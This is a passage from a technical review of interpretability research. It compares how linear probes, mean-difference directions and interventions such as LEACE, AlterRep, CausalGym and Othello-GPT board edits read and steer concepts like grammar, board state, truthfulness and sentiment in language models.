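LEACE does so little damage that it can erase a property from every layer at once. Erasing part of speech raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 30B from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. A model that predicted tokens only from their frequency would have a loss of 2.90. On Pythia 12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, erasing part of speech raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, above its frequency baseline of 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information alone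 should not make a model worse than that baseline, so the erasure probably disrupted Pythia in other ways too.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original BERT experiments. With INLP, two of the three failed the random-direction control. Removing the fine part of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 14.6%, but removing as many random directions lowered it to 4.9%. Removing dependency relations lowered it to 8.7%, compared with 4.7% for random directions. In both cases INLP had removed more than 760 overlapping directions from a 768-dimensional space, so there was little left to predict with.

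They then used LEACE and *mean projection*, which removes the difference between each label's average activation and the average of the rest. Both methods passed the control on all three properties. Accuracy fell to 65–71% for the fine part of speech and 79–87% for dependency relations, compared with about 94% after random removal of the same size. BERT therefore uses this information, but the loss for dependency relations is 7 to 15 percentage points instead of the original 87.

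The repetition did not include phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. But Kumar and colleagues' objection is less of a problem for the phrase-boundary result, because damage to other information can cause a drop in accuracy but is unlikely to hide one.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) also checked whether LEACE removes unrelated information, using translation models. Removing syntactic features only slightly reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at translating individual words from the activations, so most of the unrelated information remained.

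Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, suggest changing a property to its opposite instead of removing it. They tested interventions on subject-verb agreement in BERT, using separate probes to measure how completely an intervention changed the subject's number (*completeness*) and how well it preserved the number of another noun (*selectivity*, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's). An intervention's *reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two.

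At the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation across their boundaries. Its completeness was 1.00, its selectivity 0.72 and its reliability 0.83. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but at most intervention strengths AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time.

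Canby and colleagues explain this by noting that "boy" can be changed to "boys", but no English noun corresponds to a subject without a number. An activation with the number deleted is therefore unlike anything the model normally processes. It is also unlike the usual inputs to the probes used to evaluate the intervention, so part of INLP's low completeness may reflect how those probes behave on strange inputs. AlterRep's advantage was also limited to layers 10 to 12. In earlier layers, interventions based on nonlinear probes were more reliable, and no method was reliable at every layer.

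### Ranking coordinates by their importance

Researchers also used probes to find individual neurons that encode a grammatical property. They ranked the neurons with a probe, then trained the same kind of probe on only the top few to test the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that a good probe can score well even when the ranking is bad, and that neither step tests whether the model uses the neurons. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's activation between layers, not neurons inside an MLP block.

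They compared three rankings:

- **Linear** ranks coordinates by the absolute size of their weights in a linear probe.
- **Gaussian** models the activations for each label with a Gaussian distribution and adds one coordinate at a time, always choosing the one that most improves classification.
- **Probeless** ranks coordinates by the difference between the average activations for different labels, without training a probe.

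The linear ranking uses the entries of a filter, and the probeless ranking uses those of a pattern, as defined in the previous section. A coordinate that only helps cancel noise can therefore be high in the linear ranking but low in the probeless one.

Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier to separate the quality of the probe from that of the ranking. They also tested the reverse of each ranking and a random ranking. The tests covered 156 combinations of 13 grammatical attributes, nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT.

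In about half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In many others, the classifier mattered more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own best coordinates. The Gaussian classifier also had lower selectivity on control tasks, so some of its success came from memorising words. Its ranking was still the best one for small sets of coordinates, even when the linear classifier used it.

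The next step was to change the top coordinates and see what the model predicted. Setting them to zero did little. In most cases, about 400 coordinates at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, could be zero without affecting the output. Antverg and Belinkov therefore moved the activation towards another value of the attribute:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)

Here q and q′ are the average activations for the old and new values, for example past and present tense. The multiplier α is 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and decreases down the ranking. A success meant that the model kept the word but changed its form as intended, for example from "makes" to "made". On Spanish gender at layer 2, moving the top 50 coordinates in the probeless ranking succeeded for 37% of words, while setting the same number of coordinates to zero succeeded for none.

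The next table shows the success rates at layers 2, 7 and 12, at the point where changing more coordinates stopped helping.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39%, 37%, 51% | 26%, 34%, 41% | 38%, 34%, 46% |
| Spanish number | 28%, 26%, 23% | 19%, 20%, 16% | 35%, 25%, 40% |
| Spanish gender | 29%, 29%, 26% | 25%, 31%, 16% | 37%, 33%, 35% |

The Gaussian ranking, which found the most informative small sets, was usually the worst for changing the output. The probeless ranking had the highest success rate in five of the nine cases and needed 30 to 80 coordinates, compared with 50 to 150 for the linear ranking. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with, but is not identical to, the information it uses.

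However, the intervention favours the probeless ranking. It moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between averages, and the probeless ranking selects the coordinates where that difference is largest, so using that ranking tends to produce a larger change for the same number of coordinates. The probeless ranking also caused more unintended errors. On XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear and probeless rankings did about equally well. The results are evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what changes the output. They are weaker evidence that the probeless ranking finds the coordinates the model uses.

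### CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, replaced these large pushes with values from real sentences. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks made of sentence pairs such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". For a direction u of length 1, the intervention gives one sentence's activation the other sentence's component along u:

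h′ = h + ((h_other − h) · u) u

The rest of the activation stays the same. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap multiplies the odds of the other sentence's continuation. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 3 means the odds rise about twentyfold. At each layer, the benchmark takes the average effect at the word position where it is largest, then averages these values over layers.

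The study compared seven ways to choose the direction on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the only method that uses the model's output, adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the swap produces the other continuation. The linear probe, the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant use labelled activations. The remaining three are the direction of greatest variance (PCA), the line between two automatically found clusters, and a random direction.

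Because DAS can optimise for any output, Arora and colleagues added a control task. They replaced the two correct continuations with the unrelated words "dog" and "give" and subtracted each method's effect on this task from its effect on the real one. These are the averages for Pythia 6.9B:

| Direction | Effect on the grammatical choice | Effect after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
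| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two clusters | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The order in the middle column was the same for all nine models. After the control, the linear probe came first in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

A short calculation suggests why DAS scores so high. Let d be the difference between the two sentences' activations, and g the gradient of a linear output. The swap changes the output by

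(u · d) × (g · u)

The first factor is how much the sentences differ along u, and the second is how sensitive the output is to u. The product is largest when u lies halfway between the directions of d and g. In the two-neuron example with z = h₁ − h₂, changing the concept from −1 to +1 raises z by 2, but a swap along this halfway direction raises it by 2.41. A swap along a direction fitted to the output can therefore change the output more than the grammatical change it is supposed to represent.

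CausalGym also measures the effect of replacing the whole activation, which helps show whether the model uses what a method finds. On Pythia 31M, replacing the whole activation scored 2.44 on average, compared with 2.22 for the linear probe and 5.82 for DAS. In one task, "No consultant" calls for "ever" later in the sentence, while "The consultant" calls for "never". Pythia 14M chose correctly only 38% of the time, and replacing the whole activation had almost no effect (0.10). DAS still scored 5.50, so it had found a way to control the output rather than a grammatical rule that the model was following.

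The same formula helps to explain why the Fisher discriminant fails. The discriminant favours directions along which activations vary little, so the two sentences differ little along u and the swap hardly changes anything.

The linear probe's lead over the mean difference depended on tuning. Arora and colleagues found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made probe directions more effective, but did not settle why. A strong penalty turns a probe towards the mean difference, much like the λ of the previous section. On Pythia 14M, the probe scored 0.85 without a penalty, 1.18 with a moderate one and 1.05 with the strongest, close to the mean difference's 1.04. The best direction was therefore between the unpenalised probe and the mean difference. Without a penalty, the probe did worse than the mean difference on all three models used for tuning.

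The best evidence that a probe's direction drives the output comes from subject-verb agreement. When a prepositional phrase separated subject and verb, as in the author-senators example, swapping along the probe direction in Pythia 31M scored 3.28 and replacing the whole activation scored 3.31, so one direction carried nearly the full effect. The AlterRep results support this for BERT, and Antverg and Belinkov could change grammatical number in Spanish by moving a few dozen coordinates. Probes also detected phrase boundaries well at BERT's last layer, but removing them changed nothing. Probe accuracy was high in both cases, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

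### Evidence from newer models

The models in these intervention experiments all date from 2023 or earlier. In the somewhat newer Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà also changed whether verbs were singular or plural by using a direction for the subject's number, but they derived the direction from the variation in an attention head's output, not from a probe.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with more accurate syntax probes have better grammar. They trained probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They then compared the probes' accuracy with the models' scores on the BLiMP benchmark, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The accuracy of the best-known kind of syntax probe explained about 5% of the differences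 in BLiMP scores between models, and the relation was not statistically significant.

Subject-verb agreement showed no relation either. On difficult sentences, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40% to 60% of cases, where the probe had to link the subject to its verb and the model had to score the correct sentence higher. The probes did predict the model's performance on one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents. But a control probe trained on word meanings could also correlate strongly with part of that test, so syntax may not be the reason.

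Agarwal and colleagues' result is compatible with CausalGym's. Their probes recover a whole sentence structure, while CausalGym's separate two values of one feature. Probe accuracy can also fail to predict which model has better grammar even if every model uses the direction its probe finds. But the comparison does show that a syntax probe's accuracy cannot replace a test of the model's grammar.

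*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a sentence is grammatical. Overall, the probes were less accurate than comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences in a BLiMP pair. But on some of BLiMP's datasets, the probes did better in nearly all the models, so in those cases the activations distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more reliably than the model's probabilities do.

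## Othello: probe directions that change the moves a model predicts

The clearest case of a probe direction that also drives the output comes from a small transformer trained on the game Othello. It is hard to say exactly what a language model ought to represent about a sentence, but the rules of Othello fix both the position and the legal moves after any sequence of play.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the state of several squares, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

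In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move from the moves so far. The model received each move as one of 60 tokens and was never given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible.

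### The first probes and the first edits

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% for probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. A nonlinear probe can compute some of the answer itself, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed, but on the random network these probes were still wrong on about 25%, so they could not compute the board from the moves alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

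To test whether the model used this information, they changed the activation until the probe reported a different board:

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

Here L is the probe's cross-entropy loss for the edited board. The edit uses the gradient of this loss, not of a move's logit, so it isn't fitted to the moves that should follow. They applied the edit at the last token in the fourth layer and every later one, because later layers also receive information from unedited activations.

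For an edited board with N legal moves, the error measure takes the model's N most likely moves and adds the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves left out. Each wrong move counts twice because it takes the place of a legal one. Without the edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. The edit reduced the average to 0.12, or about one wrong move in 17 boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Damage to the activations could lower accuracy, but it would be unlikely to produce the correct moves for a different board.

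Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the model's top move. The squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. They describe this as a generalisation of TCAV, which uses a derivative instead of a full edit.

### From black and white to mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but changed the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These are the best accuracies across layers:

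| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of that square at that point in a game | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the gap. Let m be +1 for my disc, −1 for theirs and 0 for an empty square, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is then

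c = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose the activation contains m and t along two directions. A black disc is mine on black's turns and theirs on white's turns, and a white disc is the reverse. Over a whole game, black and white discs therefore have nearly the same average value of m, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A nonlinear probe can calculate the product.

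The 75% is about what we would expect from a probe that recognises empty squares but guesses the colour of every disc, because about half of the squares are empty on average. Garg (2026) confirmed this in *How High Is 0.6?* with a new test of the released model. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, and the positions of the discs, without their colours, were enough to explain that score. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6%, achieving 92% of the possible improvement over the strictest baseline that used only simple features of the moves.

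Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by steering, adding the probe direction w for the desired state at every layer. For a linear probe, this is close to the earlier gradient method. If the probe is certain that a square is theirs and the target is mine, the first gradient step adds α(w_mine − w_theirs). Both methods worked about equally well on 1,000 test cases:

| Edit | Errors without edit | Gradient through nonlinear probe | Adding linear probe direction |
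|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The same direction therefore detects the state of a square, and editing the activation along it changes the predicted moves as the rules require. The edit is essential to this evidence because the same probe can fit networks that use the activation in different ways.

The model's weights and attention patterns also support the new labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. They also calculated the vector that the first layer's heads write to the residual stream when a square has been played. Its cosine with the probe direction for "empty" averaged −0.86, as expected if the model uses that direction to represent whether a square is empty.

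The model had a linear direction for each square, but the first linear probes missed it because they labelled discs as black or white. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Those labels seem natural to someone looking at a board, but the rules treat the two players alike, so the model only needs to represent which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has no linear representation of a subject. A gradient from a move's logit would not have depended on the labels, although someone would still have had to work out what the resulting direction meant.

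Even in this model, a highly accurate probe doesn't always find a direction with an equally strong effect on the predicted moves. Nanda and colleagues trained another probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, and it reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 97%. But subtracting its direction to undo a flip reduced the errors by only 71%, from 1.69 to 0.49, while changing a disc's owner directly reduced them by 96%.

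### Why reading and steering agree here

The agreement has two plausible explanations. Predicting legal moves requires information equivalent to the board state, so the label is a variable necessary for the task. Random games also combine each state of a square with many arrangements of the other squares, so there are few accidental correlations that could affect a probe.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tests the first reason with transformers trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs. Random games of this variant almost never remain legal in ordinary Othello beyond move 12. The model therefore does best to treat a longer sequence that is legal in both games as ordinary Othello, and it hardly ever needs the variant's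 board. On such sequences, probes at layer 5 read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy, but the variant's board with only 67%. In a second variant, which differs from ordinary Othello only in how many trapped discs change colour, sequences often stay legal in both games for many moves, and the model kept track of both boards.

The evidence on varied inputs is less conclusive. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.2% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes were wrong on 9.4% of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports later work which found that a model trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The model also produced mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal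 ones. These results fit the explanation, but variety was not the only difference between the training sets. The championship set was almost 180 times smaller than the random one, and expert games also train a model to predict good moves.

A probe's direction may have no effect at a particular layer, even when the task needs the label and the label varies widely across inputs. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. They took two possible moves from the same position, changed the activation after the second to match the board after the first, and measured how similar the two sets of logits became. The edits worked best in the middle layers. In the last two layers, they had no visible effect on the predicted moves, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate.

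The likely reason is that the model has finished using the board by the later layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the model's procedure as updating the board, then using it to predict legal moves. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that the neurons that check whether a move traps any discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, so an edit after those layers comes too late to affect them. Results from a one-layer model trained by Hazineh and colleagues also fit this explanation. The model predicted legal moves about 95% of the time and a linear probe could read its board, but editing the board did not change its moves as intended. Only the final calculation of the logits follows the model's single layer, and that calculation cannot check a line of squares. A four-layer model with one attention head per layer did use the board.

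Chawla and colleagues found the same pattern for a different concept. In the model trained on ordinary Othello and the second variant, probes at layers 5 to 8 were about 90% accurate at estimating how likely each game was. Adding the direction that points from one game to the other at layer 5 changed the predicted moves, but adding it at layers 6 to 8 had little effect.

Editing several layers at once leaves more room for error. Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed, perhaps because the model still used unedited information from earlier layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes the general point that one layer may be enough to read a representation, but controlling it may require edits wherever the model builds or uses it.

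Late in a game, the model may not need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves could increasingly be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could often work. But editing the model's representation of the board at every layer still reduced the errors in late positions from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore seems to use the board even when it also has a simpler rule.

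### How exact is the direction?

Later work confirms the result but suggests that an edit doesn't need one exact direction. Chawla and colleagues found that the probe directions for their first variant had an average cosine of only about 0.67 with those for ordinary Othello in the same model. Yet the ordinary probe edited the variant's board almost as well as the variant's own probe. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction overlaps enough with what the model uses, not that the two are identical. They also edited all eight layers at once, which may make the method less sensitive to the exact direction.

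*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) repeated the edits with near-zero errors, even when several squares were changed together. Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths for each edited square in each test case, so the low error is evidence that a suitable strength exists, but not that the same strength always works. They also found that the 192 directions (64 squares with three states each) are not independent. A probe built by multiplying one vector per square with one per state reached the same 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters. The squares' vectors partly reproduced the layout of the board. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model stores the board in this form.

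### The dispute over chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended linear board probes to a chess model trained on real games. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested edits on a 12-layer chess model trained on games from the website Lichess. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits based on sparse autoencoders, judged by the probability the model gave to legal moves after an edit. The probes labelled pieces by their absolute colour, so these labels can work in chess even though they failed in Othello, perhaps because chess pieces never change colour.

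Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reach the opposite conclusion about most of their 24 chess models. They had an opponent play legal moves chosen to make a model respond with an illegal one. One opponent chose the moves that most increased the error of a linear board probe, which should have worked well if the model relied on the board state that the probe decodes. A model trained on 16 million human games played an illegal move in only about 6% of games against this opponent. It did so in 29% of games when it chose its opponent's moves itself, with any illegal ones corrected.

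Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradient of the probe's loss with the gradient of the next-move loss at the final layer. Their average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state and the next move depend on separate parts of the activation.

This is good evidence about the final layer, but weak evidence about the rest of the model. Hazineh and colleagues similarly found that probes in the last layers of Othello-GPT were accurate but had no causal effect, while edits to its middle layers changed the moves it predicted. The gradients are also hard to interpret because, in a random game, the next-move loss depends largely on which of many legal moves the player happened to choose, and that choice can't be predicted from the board. The loss gradient could therefore be perpendicular to the probe's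 even if the board determined which moves the model treated as legal. Editing the middle layers would be a more direct test.

Another of their results is harder to dismiss. When the attack on the probe did produce an illegal move, they checked whether that move would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. For models trained on the three largest datasets, it would have been legal in only 2% to 19% of cases. The remaining moves were illegal on the probe's board too, so a misread board does not explain them. A board probe can therefore detect the position correctly without tracking the model's errors, and monitoring it would miss most of these illegal moves.

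## Truthfulness and sentiment: the best direction for reading and the best for steering

The truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review correlate with many other properties of a text, unlike the state of an Othello board, and a probe can use any of these properties to classify well. Several studies have found that directions that detect such a concept about equally well can differ a lot in how well they steer it.

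### Similar accuracy, different effects

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA 7B to tell true answers from false ones. The probe on the best head was 83.3% accurate. They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes by adding

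α σ θ

to each head's output. Here θ is the head's direction for truth, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The direction θ could be the probe's weights w or the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. Li and colleagues point out that steering with the weights is equivalent to taking one gradient step on the activation h to raise the probe's probability of "truthful". A linear probe's score is w · h, so its gradient with respect to h is w, and the step does not depend on what later layers do with the activation.

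Sadeghi and Becker summarise the outcome of that comparison as the mean difference being able to steer better, and cite Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) for the same finding. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) agrees, although it edited activations differently. It reflected each activation about its average m along a probe direction w of length 1:

h′ = h − 2 ((h − m) · w) w

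A score above the average becomes one equally far below it. The mean difference affected the output more than the other directions compared, but its effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where it was the most robust probe.

*AxBench* repeated the comparison on 500 concepts, each with 144 training examples, in two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is low when a direction inserts the concept but ruins the answer. For each concept, *AxBench* chose the best of 14 steering strengths on one set of instructions and computed the scores below on a second set.

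| Direction or method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Vector trained only to change the output | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
| Plain gradients | 0.246 | not tested |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Neither steered well compared with asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

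Of the directions compared here, the vector trained only to change the output is the closest to one chosen by an output gradient. Its training followed the gradient of the language model's loss to make responses containing the concept more likely, yet it steered worst. This is weak evidence against output gradients in general, because on 500 AxBench concepts another study's trained shift steered almost as well as light fine-tuning. The details of the training probably matter a great deal.

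For its two gradient baselines, *AxBench* trained a separate classifier on the model's last layer to recognise the concept, then computed the gradient of that classifier's output, rather than the model's own output, with respect to the activations at an earlier layer. Each token's score was the sum of the absolute values over all coordinates. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the score measures how sensitive the classifier is to a token, which need not be large where the concept is present. An AUROC below 0.5 means that texts without the concept usually scored higher than texts with it. The low scores are evidence against this way of detecting concepts, but they do not show how well a gradient of the model's output would work as a steering direction.

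### A path from the probe to the mean difference

Comparing two fixed directions can show which one steers better, but the best direction may be neither of them. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured reading and steering along a whole family:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ the within-class covariance and I the identity matrix. As before, a small λ gives a direction much like the Fisher discriminant, and a large one gives a direction close to the mean difference. Every direction in the family has length 1.

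The unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because activation sizes differ enormously between models. In the two-neuron example, λ = τ gives a direction 27 degrees from the mean difference. The family contained the directions for 13 values of λ, from τ/1000 to 1000τ, plus the mean difference itself.

The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each read and steered at a layer slightly before the middle. The labelled texts were 5,882 true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness, and 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. The directions were computed from half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

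A direction's reading performance was its AUROC on the held-out texts. Steering added the direction in proportion to the activation's length:

h′ = h + a‖h‖w

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the difference between the log-likelihood of the true answer and that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model read the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

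A direction could score higher in such a comparison just by disturbing the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that had the same side effect on neutral text. They measured this side effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, after each of 200 Wikipedia sentences unrelated to either concept. They first steered with the mean-difference direction at a fixed strength, which gave a divergence between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept. They then read off every other direction's effect at the strength that produced the same divergence.

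| Concept | Model | Best AUROC in the family | Effect of the mean difference | Effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference | Effect of the best intermediate direction, relative to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
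| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.27 |

An effect of 0.33 means the true answer became about 1.4 times as likely relative to the best false one. At λ = τ, close to the best value for reading, steering LLaMA with the same side effect raised this relative likelihood by a factor of only about 1.07.

Reading was best at τ or 3τ in every row, while steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ. At the mean difference itself, the AUROC had fallen to between 0.60 and 0.89. In the extreme case, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, hardly better than guessing, yet steering with it raised the answer margin by 0.56.

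A score along the mean difference also picks up unrelated variation along that direction, and in Gemma most of the vector's length seems to lie in directions where such variation is large. Steering adds the same vector every time, so this variation does not add noise to its effect in the same way.

### How general is the separation?

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer in the intended direction. For each curve, they took the range of directions that scored within one standard error of the best. They counted the steering range as closer to the mean difference if one end was closer than the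 corresponding end of the reading range and the other end was no further away. The two ranges did not overlap in 55 of the 59 cases.

The 60 combinations come from the same three models and two datasets, so they are not 60 independent confirmations. But they do rule out an unlucky choice of layer as the explanation for the separation.

In the sweep, LLaMA also showed a pattern like the one in Othello-GPT's last layers. Truthfulness was about equally readable at layers 10 and 28, where the best reading direction had AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.937, but the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011. By contrast, the steering effect for sentiment was 1.135 at layer 28. The side-effect budget varied by layer, so these effects are not strictly comparable, but that alone probably doesn't explain the drop to almost nothing for truthfulness.

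A third concept fits the pattern less well. On 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, Sadeghi and Becker labelled a question "unknown" if none of the model's six answers was correct, then steered the model towards that label. They examined wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when resampled. Steering with the mean difference increased the share of these that became "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points for LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. The probe direction increased it by 32, 28 and 18 points, about as much as the mean difference for Qwen and Gemma.

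One likely reason is that the best probes for this concept had λ between 3τ and 32τ, which already put them some way towards the mean difference. The labels may also matter. Most of the questions labelled "unknown" were ones the model had declined to answer, so the probe was largely predicting the behaviour that steering was supposed to produce. TruthfulQA labels, by contrast, depend on the facts and not on the model's behaviour.

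### The gain from an intermediate direction

For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference at the same level of side effects. Sadeghi and Becker chose the direction on one held-out set and measured the gain on another, so picking the one of many directions that happened to score best does not explain the gain.

The choice of texts explains much of the gain, however. The directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma (ratios of 1.03 and 0.99) and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also steered much less effectively, with 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect instead of 76% to 100%. Evidently, the mean difference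 computed from the longer excerpts was a poor match for the steering prompts, which left room for an intermediate direction to improve on it.

For truthfulness, matching the texts appeared to have the opposite effect because it weakened the mean difference. In Gemma, an intermediate direction then had 1.87 times the effect of the mean difference, whose own effect had fallen from 0.56 to 0.19. The intermediate direction's effect was 0.39, less than the mean difference had before the texts were matched.

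With the original texts, the sentiment gain appeared at every layer where the mean difference had any steering effect. For truthfulness, a clear gain appeared at only some layers. Throughout these changes, including the matched texts, the best directions for reading and steering still came from different parts of the family. The position of the best steering direction is much less certain, so this study does not establish 32τ or 100τ as a general setting.

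### Carrying directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether a direction found in one model works in another. They fitted a linear map from each model to every other, because activations in different models have different lengths and coordinates. To fit the maps, they used 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels.

The map M from model A to model B carries a displacement δ forward, to Mδ. A probe needs the map N that runs from B back to A. Scoring an activation of B with A's probe w means first translating it into A's coordinates:

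w · (N h_B) = (Nᵀw) · h_B

so the probe for B is Nᵀw. This is the distinction between scores and displacements that Yao and colleagues draw for a change of coordinates, except that the two models have no exact inverse between them.

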